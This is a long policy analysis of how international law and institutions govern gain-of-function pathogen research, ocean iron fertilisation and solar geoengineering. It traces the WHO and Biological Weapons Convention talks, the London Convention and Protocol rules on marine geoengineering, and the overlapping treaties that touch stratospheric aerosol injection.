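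The United States will not be among the first to join. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, stopped taking part in the negotiations, and took the country out a year later. The WHO lost what was usually its largest donor, and its members cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The loss of American influence may matter more here than the loss of money. The United States paid for both ferret studies and now wants all governments to stop such work, but it no longer has a vote in the Assembly that could write a rule on it. One of the two official stores of smallpox virus, which are the best example of international supervision, is also now in a country outside the WHO.

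The Covid-19 pandemic, whose origin is disputed, did not settle the matter. Some scientists and governments suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others think the evidence points to infected animals. In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not shared information that the group had asked for and that the WHO had no power to demand.

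The dispute clearly influenced American policy, including the 2024 rules and, more obviously, the ban on funding research in countries of concern. Its international effect was much smaller, and possibly harmful. An international rule on laboratory safety needs the cooperation of China and the United States, and after 2020 any such proposal could look like an accusation against one of them. Covid-19 gave governments a strong reason to agree on preventing leaks, but it also made it harder for the two most important governments to discuss the subject.

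### Four years of talks on the Biological Weapons Convention

The other forum was the BWC. Its members had not negotiated seriously on verification since 2001, when the United States said it could not accept any outcome of talks on a binding protocol. In 2022 they set up a working group to examine seven subjects, including compliance, scientific developments and national implementation. Its mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), allows it to consider legally binding measures and requires it to work by consensus. The members wanted it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

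They also asked it to design two new mechanisms. One would review scientific and technological developments and advise the members. Under the draft, experts would serve in a personal capacity, a group open to the members would discuss the science, and governments would receive annual reports. The other would match countries that need help with peaceful biology to countries that can offer it, and a trust fund would pay for projects. The two are politically linked because many developing countries care most about access to technology, while others put more weight on science advice and compliance, and neither group wants to give the other its mechanism first. The negotiators arranged the two texts to mirror each other.

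The December 2025 session was supposed to finish the work. When it closed, delegates had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and agreed on about half the text. In CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), Richard Guthrie, who reports on the meetings for a network of campaign groups, blamed repetition, above all by Iran, which kept reopening points on which no other delegation had supported it. The convention's annual meetings could not take over the task because Russia's objections to how observers might take part had reduced them to formalities since 2022.

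CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) described the progress made at an extra session in February 2026 as modest. By August the working group had spent 50 working days on substance and had ten left. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that on the opening day, delegates refused to confirm wording they had already accepted in private. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, ended the day's meeting early and told them to consider whether they wanted to be serious.

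Russia and Iran had objected most in recent sessions, but other states had objections too. The United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, less than a year after President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that it would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI. It also opposed letting non-members such as the European Union pay into the trust fund, and wanted to delete a mention of voluntary guidelines for scientists named after the Chinese city of Tianjin. In a dispute that has gone on for decades, importing countries wanted to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries wanted to keep the decision to themselves.

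CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text by the end of the week, with five working days left. That figure somewhat overstates their progress, because the remaining passages include the hardest questions, such as whether the new bodies would themselves have to decide by consensus. Every paragraph is also conditional on the whole, so a failure at the end would release governments from everything they had accepted. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding".

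The tenth session, the last under the present mandate, is due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026). If it succeeds, its recommendations go to a review conference in 2027. Some delegates have raised the possibility of using the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead if the session fails. That treaty has no provisions on sharing technology to argue over, but because it only bans use, it is even less relevant to laboratory accidents than the Convention is.

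Success would help only indirectly with gain-of-function research. The chair warned in August that AI had begun to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and a standing group of scientists could alert governments to such developments. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) also recommends that the new measures cover risks that AI enables, along with threats to agriculture and materiel. But the October 2025 draft mostly encouraged members to promote voluntary codes of conduct and watch for new technologies. Its provisions on national controls addressed intentional misuse, so the gap for peaceful experiments would remain.

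### Proposals for an international authority

The idea of an international body to review such experiments in advance is older than the ferret studies. In 2007 John Steinbruner and colleagues at the University of Maryland designed a three-tier system. A local committee would approve work of potential concern, a national authority work of moderate concern, and an international authority would decide on the few experiments that could create something more dangerous than existing diseases. Scientists and laboratories would need licences, and the rules would apply equally to universities, companies and governments. In 2020 Kazakhstan's president proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety, which would answer to the UN Security Council. Neither proposal has led to negotiations.

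One reason is that nobody agrees on what such an authority would oversee. The American definition covered three kinds of virus in 2014, enhanced pandemic pathogens in 2017, two merged categories in 2024 and any agent with one of seven outcomes in 2026. The 189 members of a treaty would find it even harder than a single government to settle on a lasting definition. A short list of pathogens would be easy to apply but would miss new ones. A definition by outcome covers new agents but can also include research on tuberculosis.

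Virologists worry that an international committee would delay work that may be urgent during an outbreak, and that a cautious one might refuse experiments that would have led to a vaccine. This objection is stronger the more research the committee covers. If it reviewed only attempts to make a virus spread more easily among people, it would probably see a few projects a year, and most virologists would never deal with it. It would be a mistake to supervise only the laboratories with the highest safety rating, although that would be simpler. Both ferret studies took place one level below that, in laboratories with extra precautions, and the world has far more laboratories at that level.

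Objections based on sovereignty and defence are harder to overcome by narrowing the task. The Pandemic Agreement says that the WHO's staff may not dictate national policies, and the governments that wrote this in are unlikely to let foreigners veto their experiments. Defence laboratories study the most dangerous agents to protect against them, and their owners do not want outsiders to learn which weaknesses they have found. When the United States rejected the draft protocol to the BWC in 2001, it argued that inspections would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Its 2026 policy allows a faster review for research critical to national security. Russia has pressed for members to declare military laboratories abroad, a demand aimed mainly at American ones.

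An authority could exempt defence work, but it would then miss some of the riskiest research and give every government a reason to call a project defensive. The inspections of the two smallpox laboratories are a poor model for overseeing research on influenza and coronaviruses, which laboratories in dozens of countries study. Many of those countries would see little benefit in being inspected.

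## Ocean fertilisation: a treaty on dumping extends its reach

Governments dealt with ocean fertilisation far more quickly than with dangerous pathogen research. In July 2007 the scientific advisers to two treaties on dumping at sea raised concerns about it, while a company was planning to spread iron in the Pacific. By the end of October 2008 the treaties' members had agreed that only research should go ahead. They adopted a binding version in 2013, but it has still not entered into force.

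### Iron, plankton and carbon

Phytoplankton, microscopic algae that drift near the sea surface, take up carbon dioxide as they grow. In many parts of the ocean a lack of iron limits their growth, so spreading iron from a ship can set off a bloom. Animals and bacteria consume most of the algae near the surface, which releases the carbon, but some carbon sinks and may stay in deep water for a long time. Rabitz (2023), in *Climate Engineering*, traces field experiments back to the 1990s, including one in the eastern Pacific in 1995 that had mixed results.

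The risks of ocean fertilisation include harmful algal blooms, loss of oxygen in the water and changes to food webs, according to *Marine geoengineering*, an overview by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Currents can carry these effects into other countries' waters.

In 2007 a company called Planktos proposed to fertilise an area of ocean near the Galapagos Islands and sell carbon credits. No international rule mentioned such a project, and the closest rules were about waste. On the high seas, a ship is mainly under the authority of the state whose flag it flies, so if one government objected, a company could look for a ship registered elsewhere.

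### What counts as dumping

The London Convention of 1972 requires its members to ban the dumping of the most harmful substances, listed in an annex, and to require permits for everything else. The London Protocol of 1996, in force since 2006, instead prohibits all dumping except for a short list of materials, which also need a permit. States wrote the Protocol to replace the Convention, but many have joined only the Convention, which has 87 members to the Protocol's 55. The members of the two treaties meet together every year, and the IMO is their secretariat.

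Both treaties define dumping as deliberate disposal but exempt the "placement of matter for a purpose other than the mere disposal thereof", as long as the placement is not contrary to the treaty's aims. Without such an exemption, anyone who lowered a scientific instrument into the sea or built an artificial reef might need a dumping permit.

A company fertilising the ocean could argue that the rules on dumping did not apply because it was placing iron in the sea for a purpose other than disposal. A critic could answer that both treaties aim to protect the sea, so fertilisation that threatened marine life would count as dumping. Nobody could be sure which argument was right because nobody knew how much harm a large project would do.

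Whether fertilisation counted as dumping mattered most under the Protocol. Rabitz explains that if it did, a government could still license most fertilisers under the Convention, but under the Protocol the fertiliser had to be either natural organic matter or inert, inorganic geological material. Iron would be hard to describe as inert, because fertilisation depends on plankton responding to it.

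Few if any governments supported large-scale fertilisation, but several, mostly in developed countries, worried that a broad rule would restrict scientists. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the general treaty on the use of the oceans, protects the freedom to do marine research on the high seas.

### A new reading of an old text

Later in 2007, the members of both treaties expressed the same concern that their advisers had stated in July. Planktos failed to raise enough money and blamed a "highly effective disinformation campaign" by its opponents. The members still adopted a resolution by consensus in October 2008.

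The resolution defines ocean fertilisation as any human activity with "the principal intention of stimulating primary productivity in the oceans", or the growth of algae and other plants. It places all such activities within the scope of both treaties. Under the resolution, legitimate research counts as placement and may go ahead if it does not conflict with the treaties' aims, but governments should not allow any other fertilisation.

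The members agreed on how to read the treaties without amending them, so no parliament had to ratify anything, but this also meant that the resolution is not legally binding. It gave the IMO no new powers, and national authorities still decide whether to issue a permit.

The resolution did not settle which research was legitimate, and the question came up within three months. In January 2009 a German and Indian team set out to fertilise a patch of open ocean with iron in an experiment called LOHAFEX. After environmental groups protested, the German research ministry suspended the work, commissioned reviews of its likely effects and legality, and then let it proceed. Because there were no agreed criteria, the ministry had to judge research it was also funding. The iron produced a bloom, but small animals ate much of it and little carbon sank, which was discouraging for anyone hoping to sell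 carbon credits.

In October 2010, the members adopted a framework of agreed criteria for assessing proposals. A government first has to decide whether a proposal is properly scientific. Economic interests should not influence the experiment, and nobody should profit directly from it or its results. The government then assesses the environmental risks and decides whether the project is compatible with the treaties. The framework applies to experiments of any size, though small ones need less information, as the Oxford international lawyer Catherine Redgwell (2025) notes in *Technological Change and the Law of the Sea*.

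In 2012 a Canadian company, Haida Salmon Restoration, ignored all this and spread about 120 tonnes of iron fertiliser in the Pacific off the islands of Haida Gwaii. The businessman who ran the Planktos scheme also ran this company. An indigenous community had reportedly paid 2.5 million US dollars in the hope of more salmon. The company also seems to have promised to repay the money from carbon credits, although no carbon market would have accepted them. Rabitz reports that the bloom covered more than 30,000 square kilometres and that salmon stocks rose, but salmon numbers vary so much from year to year that a rise after a single release is weak evidence of a benefit.

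The project counted as ocean fertilisation even though its purpose was to help salmon, because the definition covers activities intended to make algae grow, whatever the reason. It would almost certainly have failed the 2010 test because of the expected profit. But the test only works if somebody submits a proposal. The release became public months after it happened, when the Canadian authorities could only investigate. The treaties have no inspectors of their own, and the other members could do little more than issue a statement of concern.

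### The amendment of 2013

In 2010 the members said they wanted a "global, transparent and effective" system of control. On 18 October 2013 the members of the Protocol adopted one in *Resolution LP.4(8)* (2013), an amendment on marine geoengineering. The term covers deliberate interventions that manipulate natural processes in the sea, for climate or other purposes, and could do harm.

Under a new article, governments must not allow anyone to place matter in the sea for an activity on a new list, unless the list provides for a permit. So far the list contains only ocean fertilisation, which governments may permit only for legitimate research, but members can add other techniques later. The amendment is narrower than the IMO's overview suggests, which describes it as a prohibition on "all" marine geoengineering. Unlisted techniques stay under the old rules on dumping and placement, with the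 same doubts about purpose.

A further annex turns the tests for research into conditions for a permit. Scientists must explain why other methods could not answer their question, submit to peer review, commit to publishing the results and have funding in place before they start. The government must consult those with a stake in the project and should seek the consent of countries in the affected region. If it lacks the information to judge the effects, it must refuse the permit. It should also consider advice from independent international experts, but it makes the decision itself.

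### Why agreement was quick and ratification slow

The members took about fifteen months to get from the first warning to the 2008 resolution. Their mandate already nearly covered fertilisation, since the treaties dealt with people who put matter into the sea from ships, and fertilisation differed only in its purpose. Peaceful experiments on viruses are much further from anything in the BWC. The dumping treaties also had standing groups of scientists who could issue a warning, and an annual meeting that could act on it. Planktos gave the members a specific project to discuss.

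The lack of opposition probably mattered most. Any member could have blocked the consensus, but none had an established industry to protect. The governments that worried about research got an exemption for it.

It is harder to judge how much the resolution achieved. Planktos ran out of money before the members adopted it, and without buyers for the credits, there might have been little commercial fertilisation anyway.

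Ratification of the 2013 amendment has gone badly. The amendment changes the Protocol's articles, so two-thirds of the members have to accept it before it takes effect. That meant 29 of 43 members in 2013 and now means 37 of 55, because the threshold rises by two for every three states that join. Changes to the annexes, by contrast, can take effect automatically, and the members used that route in 2006 to allow the storage of carbon dioxide under the seabed.

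Nine states have accepted the amendment, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol*. The United Kingdom was first, in June 2016, followed by Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Estonia and Germany. No other state accepted it between March 2020 and October 2024, when Australia did. Denmark and Croatia accepted in May 2025. Until the amendment enters into force, the resolutions of 2008 and 2010 continue to apply.

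UNCLOS partly makes up for the Protocol's small membership. It requires its 170 members to have laws on dumping that are no less effective than the global rules. Lawyers generally agree that the London Convention counts as one of these rules, but they disagree about whether the Protocol does. Redgwell thinks the amendment cannot count yet, although the 2010 framework helps to define what states must do before they allow an experiment.

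The success of the 2008 resolution may be one reason for the delay. A government that already follows it gains little by spending parliamentary time on a ban that would change nothing in its own ports. Nobody has had a commercial reason to hurry the ban either, as some governments did with an earlier amendment to the Protocol, adopted in 2009 to let states export carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed. That amendment faces the same threshold and had only 15 acceptances by November 2025, as Dixon (2025) reports in *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*. But some governments had carbon dioxide to ship, so in 2019 the members agreed that states could apply the amendment provisionally. Twelve states have done so, and there are ten bilateral agreements, many with Norway.

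### Alkaline seawater, sunken seaweed and brighter clouds

Meanwhile engineers and companies have moved on to other methods. A scientific review for the UN in 2019 catalogued 27 approaches to marine geoengineering and found too little information for a robust assessment of any of them. In 2022 the members of the London treaties picked four techniques for priority evaluation:

- adding alkaline material to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide;
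- growing or collecting seaweed or crop waste and sinking it in deep water;
- making the sea surface more reflective with bubbles, foam or particles;
- spraying fine sea salt into low clouds to make them brighter.

The following year the parties stated that activities using such techniques should be deferred unless they were legitimate research, according to the IMO's report on the *45th Consultative Meeting of Contracting Parties to the London Convention*.

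The members have not agreed on how to regulate the four. The obvious course is to add them to the 2013 list, but some members question whether they can amend an amendment that is not yet in force. The alternative is another non-binding resolution. A group of legal experts presented a draft in August 2024, and the members were still working on the text at the end of 2025.

The members agree that the other three techniques meet the Protocol's definition of marine geoengineering, but they disagree about whether the treaties cover cloud brightening, in which a ship at sea sprays salt into the air to reflect sunlight. A treaty on dumping can be extended to new ways of putting things into the water, but it was never designed to regulate the atmosphere. Redgwell doubts that a distinction between ocean and atmosphere can be maintained if the effects eventually reach the sea. Australia has already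 tested the method over the Great Barrier Reef.

Commercial interests are also stronger than in 2007. Many private projects now aim to sell carbon credits, and Dixon describes concern among governments and campaigners that some have no permit and do not share their scientific results. The Climate Law Blog's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) found that members disagreed about whether commercial removal of carbon dioxide at sea is appropriate. Their latest *Statement on Marine Geoengineering* commits them to seek a common interpretation of the clause that bars financial gain from experiments. The clause was easy to accept when it applied to Planktos, but it could now exclude companies that some governments rely on to develop the technology.

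Demand for ocean fertilisation may well grow. The UN Environment Programme expects warming to pass 1.5°C within the next decade, and Webb (2026), in *New National Academies of Sciences’ Report on Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal*, argues that countries must remove carbon dioxide on a large scale as well as cut emissions quickly. In October 2026 the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal Policy* proposed a new authority under UNCLOS to regulate the field. The authority could draw on UNCLOS's membership, which is three times the size of the London Protocol's, though the United States has joined neither treaty.

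## Solar geoengineering: many treaties touch it and none governs it

No international body has a mandate over what aircraft put into the stratosphere, whereas the members of the London treaties have one over what ships put into the sea. Several treaties each deal with some effect of solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), but lawyers disagree about whether the treaties together amount to a rule.

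### Cooling the planet with a thin haze

The best-known method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or some other material about 20 kilometres up to form a haze of tiny particles that reflects a little sunlight back to space. Volcanic eruptions have cooled the planet in this way. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world was about half a degree cooler the following year. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them.

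The haze would not reduce carbon dioxide, which would keep acidifying the oceans. It could damage the ozone layer, reduce average rainfall and move rain from one region to another. If the flights stopped suddenly while greenhouse gas levels were still high, the warming that the haze had masked would return within years, too fast for many species to adapt. Many critics fear that governments would make less effort to cut emissions if they had a cheap way to hold temperatures down.

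Published estimates of the direct cost of solar geoengineering run from a few billion to tens of billions of dollars a year, which dozens of governments could afford. Limiting emissions requires nearly all the large economies to cooperate, but a single government with suitable aircraft could start to cool the whole planet. Alemanno and Sugiyama (2026), in *Regulating the Unthinkable*, conclude that the risk of someone acting alone is growing. A company could hardly run a global programme for decades without a government's support, but it could begin on a small scale with balloons.

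### What the existing treaties cover

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) does not govern SRM, though it may seem the obvious treaty to do so. Almost every state belongs to it, although President Trump ordered the United States to leave in January 2026. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations, which SRM does not change. Spraying aerosols would neither fulfil nor breach a government's main duties under the treaty, which are to report and limit its emissions.

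The Paris Agreement, which the UNFCCC's members negotiated in 2015, complicates this because its best-known goal is a temperature. Governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, and someone could argue that SRM serves that goal. The lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors reject this argument in a recent article. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports their reasoning that governments have accepted a definition from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific assessment body, under which limiting warming to 1.5°C means following a path with little or no overshoot. Going far past 1.5°C and then using SRM to bring the temperature back down would therefore not meet the goal. This reading is persuasive, but it does not make SRM unlawful under the agreement, which has no provision on it.

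The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) has come closest to a rule. Campaigners and many academics call its 2010 decision X/33 a de facto moratorium, but the text is more qualified than that label implies. According to the CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, the decision invites governments to "consider" its guidance in the light of their national circumstances. The guidance is that governments should allow no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there are effective global controls, an adequate scientific basis, and proper consideration of the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks. Small scientific studies "in a controlled setting" are exempt if the need for specific data justifies them and their likely impacts have been thoroughly assessed beforehand.

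A provisional footnote describes geoengineering as any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight, or increases the uptake of carbon, on a large scale and may affect biodiversity. The decision does not specify how small a study must be to qualify for the exemption, or whether a balloon in the open air can count as a controlled setting. A commercial release of a few grams of sulphur dioxide is not research, so the exemption does not cover it. But the company could argue that it needs no exemption, because so little gas cannot affect biodiversity.

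The decision is not binding, but it draws on Article 3 of the convention, which is. Article 3 makes members responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction. The United States is not a member, so it has no such duty under the convention. Ruddigkeit and colleagues note that American negotiators did not object to references to the decision in UN talks in 2019 and 2024. This is fairly weak evidence of acceptance, because staying silent in a negotiation does not commit a government to anything.

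In a 2012 decision, *Climate-related geoengineering*, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) noted the lack of effective global controls and found "no common understanding on where such mechanisms would be best placed". They added that customary law, including the duty to assess environmental impacts, would form only an "incomplete basis for global regulation". They also asked one another to report what they had done to carry out the 2010 decision. Two requests, in 2013 and 2015, brought replies from Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia. A 2016 decision in InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, acknowledges that "very few Parties" had responded. Nobody knows how many of the convention's 196 members have ever applied the moratorium.

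In November 2024 the members used firmer language. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024) reaffirms the 2010 text, "urges" members to ensure that they implement it, and again asks for reports. Pacific island states led by Fiji had also drafted a paragraph warning that geoengineering could do serious and irreversible harm and expressing concern about the growth of uncontrolled field experiments. According to the ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), every delegation in the drafting group had accepted the paragraph, but Saudi Arabia alone had it struck out in the final session. ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, attributes the objection to Saudi oil interests. One objection was enough because the members decide by consensus.

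The ozone treaties have the widest membership and the firmest duties. The Vienna Convention requires its 198 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, to control harmful activities and cooperate in research on them. The treaties' scientific panel devoted a chapter of its 2022 assessment to stratospheric aerosols, and in 2023 the parties to the Montreal Protocol noted that injections might harm ozone. The Protocol phases out listed chemicals, which do not include sulphur dioxide, but the parties could add it. They stretched their mandate in 2016, when they agreed to limit hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate but barely affect ozone. The treaties currently apply to SRM only as far as it threatens ozone, so a government could change the world's rainfall without breaching them if it used particles that did not harm ozone.

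The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) bans its members from hostile use of environmental modification against one another if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. It has been in force since 1978 and has 78 members, including the United States and China. Like the Biological Weapons Convention's ban, ENMOD's depends on purpose. It expressly exempts peaceful uses, and a government that cooled the planet would surely describe its purpose as peaceful. Some lawyers think the ban applies only in armed conflict. Ruddigkeit and colleagues expect that the meaning of "hostile" could widen if armed forces became involved in SRM. That is possible, but the members have not held a review conference since 1992, so they have had little opportunity to widen it.

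The World Meteorological Organization, with 187 member states and six territories, can study the effects of SRM on weather but cannot regulate it. The UN Security Council could impose sanctions if it judged that one country's aerosol programme threatened international peace, unless that country was one of the five permanent members or had the support of one. Human rights law may also apply, since a failed monsoon would affect people's access to food and water. In 2023 an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council concluded, in a non-binding opinion, that developing such technologies would not meet human rights standards.

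### Nairobi, Yerevan and Antalya

Switzerland has twice tried to get the UN Environment Assembly to take up solar geoengineering. The Assembly brings all UN members to Nairobi every two years to set the agenda of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Switzerland wanted governments to agree on the facts first, so neither attempt would have created a regulator.

Their draft of March 2019 asked UNEP to assess geoengineering, meaning both carbon removal and SRM, and to look at how the world might govern it. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. They argued that the IPCC should do any such assessment, and that carbon removal and SRM were too different to assess together. The second argument has some merit, because many governments rely on carbon removal in their climate plans and hardly any rely on SRM. Choosing the IPCC suited the opponents, because it summarises research and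 does not recommend policies, so its report would have been less likely to lead to rules. Switzerland withdrew the draft.

In February 2024 Switzerland returned with a narrower proposal, for a group of experts to examine the risks and possible uses of SRM alone. This time much of the resistance came from governments that wanted stricter limits. African environment ministers had called in 2023 for a global mechanism to prevent the use of SRM. African delegations, Colombia, Mexico and some Pacific states feared that an official expert group would make the technology respectable, and they wanted the text to stress precaution and the CBD's decision. The United States and Saudi Arabia were unwilling to accept new restrictions and again preferred to leave the subject to the IPCC.

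Negotiators tried to save the proposal by replacing the expert group with a repository, in which UNEP would only have collected existing research and the views of governments. Delegates still could not agree on how the accompanying text should describe the technology or whether it should point towards non-use, and Switzerland withdrew this draft as well. Governments with opposite aims had both preferred no decision to a weak one. Without a decision, those that opposed SRM could still rely on the CBD moratorium, which was weak enough to let other governments keep their options open.

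When the Assembly met again in December 2025, SRM was not on the agenda and no government tabled a draft. Hassan and Thompson, who work for an organisation that promotes public deliberation on solar geoengineering, found that it was discussed only in corridors and side events (*UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*, 2025). The Assembly did adopt 11 resolutions and three decisions, one of them on the environmental sustainability of AI (United Nations, 2025). But governments could not agree on how to reflect the findings of UNEP's flagship environmental report, so they did not adopt its summary for policymakers. Hassan and Thompson reasonably ask how the same governments would cope with SRM, where the science is far less certain.

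UNEP went ahead without a new mandate and published a working paper in May 2026. According to its critics, the paper found that SRM is not currently a viable response to climate change but that continued research under global oversight is prudent. UNEP may publish such advice, but it cannot require governments to submit experiments to that oversight.

The CBD's members met again in Yerevan in October 2026 and approved all the major texts, as Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports. A year earlier, according to TWN, the draft on biodiversity and climate change was still full of bracketed wording that governments had not agreed on. Geoengineering does not seem to have been prominent at the meeting. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) highlights decisions on subjects from invasive species to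 synthetic biology, but not on geoengineering. The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, complained in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that the members had postponed safeguards to stop climate measures from harming nature.

Three weeks later, campaigners at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, were still citing the 2024 decision as the CBD's reaffirmation of the moratorium. The conference ran from 9 to 22 November and ended without agreeing its main decision. Callari (2026), in *The Six Biggest Takeaways From COP31*, blames clashes over fossil fuels and finance. The draft decision acknowledged that warming would probably exceed 1.5°C within a few years, which is the usual starting point for arguments for SRM. But the dispute over technology was mostly about carbon removal and carbon capture, according to the Global Justice Ecology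 Project's *COP31 Slammed for Putting Risky and Dangerous Technologies Over Real Climate Action* (2026). The group opposes SRM as well as these methods and had good reason to publicise any decision in favour of SRM, but it mentions none.

### Is there a gap?

For years, most legal scholars who wrote about SRM described it as largely ungoverned. No treaty mentions it by name, and no international body can approve or forbid it. Some of these scholars therefore want a new treaty specifically for SRM, which would allow faster and more coherent decisions than a dozen bodies set up for other purposes could make.

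Ruddigkeit and colleagues count the impacts of SRM and find that existing treaties cover most of them. They argue that these rules make it much easier to restrict SRM than to authorise it.

Their argument relies on Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of other relevant rules between the same parties. If states created a new body with the power to approve aerosol injections, its approval would not cancel their duties to protect ozone, biodiversity and human rights. Lawyers usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one, but only where both regulate the same subject, and a treaty on SRM would have a different subject from one on biodiversity. The new body would have to satisfy all the existing treaties at once unless states ranked it above them, as they did with the UN Charter. Ruddigkeit and colleagues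 consider that highly unrealistic, since governments could not even agree to create a World Environment Organisation. An agreement not to use SRM would avoid this conflict, because a government can hardly frustrate another treaty by refraining from an activity.

The last step is less certain than the rest. Alemanno and Sugiyama summarise work by the lawyer Katalin Sulyok on how the duty to prevent serious harm across borders would apply to SRM. Sulyok considers, among other situations, a failure to use SRM that lets damage from climate change continue. If the duty applies there too, a government could use existing law to argue for injecting aerosols as well as against it. A low-lying state that expected to lose most of its land might well argue for it.

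Having a duty is also different from having someone to apply it. Under the ozone treaties, for example, each government judges its own programme first. Other governments might disagree and bring the matter to a meeting or a court, but probably only after flights had begun. Alemanno and Sugiyama fairly call the field "neither a vacuum nor a settled field", but that does not help much in deciding who should act. In 2012 the CBD's members described the existing law as incomplete and could not say where a control system belonged. The law therefore has few gaps in covering SRM's impacts but a large one in governing the activity itself, because no institution could give a government permission or refuse it at the request of its neighbours.

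A more practical disagreement concerns research. In 2022 more than 60 scholars called for an international non-use agreement, under which governments would ban outdoor experiments, deny patents, stop publicly funding the development of SRM and refuse to deploy it. Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors now argue that international law already points toward non-use. They say that precaution ordinarily means holding an activity back until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. In their view, nobody could safely obtain that evidence for SRM, because a test large enough to reveal its effects on the climate would impose the same risks as deployment. They would leave ordinary research on the atmosphere and climate unrestricted.

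They also think that people who call for more research misunderstand the problem. More data cannot settle who should control the world's temperature, and inviting vulnerable communities to take part in research is no substitute for giving them the power to refuse. One of the co-authors, Aarti Gupta, also helped to write the article by Ruddigkeit and colleagues. That does not make either the legal map or the case for non-use wrong, but it does mean that they are not independent.

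Supporters of governed research think ignorance is the greater danger. In 2021 the US National Academies proposed that the United States spend $100 million to $200 million over five years on a research programme with public oversight. Hassan and Thompson report that many of the African and youth groups they met in Nairobi opposed unilateral experiments but wanted to learn enough to judge the technology for themselves. One participant said, "Not talking about it doesn't stop it from being decided somewhere else." The sample is selective, since it was gathered by people who favour such conversations, and some participants wanted a moratorium. The worry is still sound, because if only a few rich countries understand SRM, the others will depend on them in a crisis.

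Alemanno and Sugiyama describe a related dispute about how to weigh the risks. Jonathan Wiener and colleagues want to compare the dangers of SRM with those of the warming it would reduce, through repeated international assessments and a transparent monitoring system. Duncan McLaren objects that such comparisons tend to pit an ideally managed SRM programme against realistic, imperfect efforts to cut emissions, and that they leave out other drastic options, such as closing down the fossil fuel industry much faster. Davies and Vinders, who studied precaution in European Union law, question the precautionary argument for banning SRM. In their view, the precautionary principle can guide a decision under uncertainty but cannot determine whether it is riskier to use SRM or to do without it, so people who want a ban on precautionary grounds must be relying on something else, such as a conviction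 that humans should not interfere with nature on this scale.

Much of this disagreement is about what research can establish without large-scale use. Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist and another co-author of the case for non-use, says that only full deployment would reveal what SRM does to the climate and to ecosystems. That is probably close to true for regional rainfall, but it is less convincing for questions such as how a particular particle reacts with ozone, which scientists can study in a laboratory or with a very small release. Such work could show that a method is too dangerous to pursue, though it could never prove one safe. Opponents reply that research also creates careers, equipment and lobbies, and Hassan and Thompson acknowledge that risk.

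### What happened when companies and governments acted

In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons carrying a small amount of sulphur dioxide from Mexico, without telling the Mexican government. It then sold "cooling credits", claiming that one gram of the gas in the stratosphere offsets a year of warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide. After the launches became public, Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, citing the CBD moratorium and the lack of notice or consent.

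This is the best evidence for the view of Ruddigkeit and colleagues. A non-binding decision, twelve years old and seldom reported on, gave a government a ready justification for acting within weeks. But the decision had not prevented the launches, and no international body took part in the response. Make Sunsets then moved to Nevada. The United States is outside the CBD, and its 1971 federal law on weather modification requires people to report such activities but not to get permission. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company under American law.

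The amounts in those balloons were far too small to affect the climate. Stardust, a company founded in Israel in 2023, has more serious plans and is developing its own reflective particle and the equipment to disperse it. In October 2025 it raised $60 million from investors, bringing its total to about $75 million. The company has said it would deploy the technology only for governments. That is somewhat reassuring, but its investors will presumably want a government to buy it.

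No treaty prevents a company from designing particles and raising money. The rules that Ruddigkeit and colleagues map apply to harm, and Stardust has not caused any. The Vienna Convention requires governments, but not the firm, to share information about technologies that may affect ozone, including commercial information and the availability of patents. Patent law may matter more at this stage. Alemanno and Sugiyama discuss Cheng's proposal for special rules on SRM inventions, so that the knowledge serves the public rather than a private owner. Governments can already refuse patents on grounds of public order or morality, but they have not agreed to do so for SRM.

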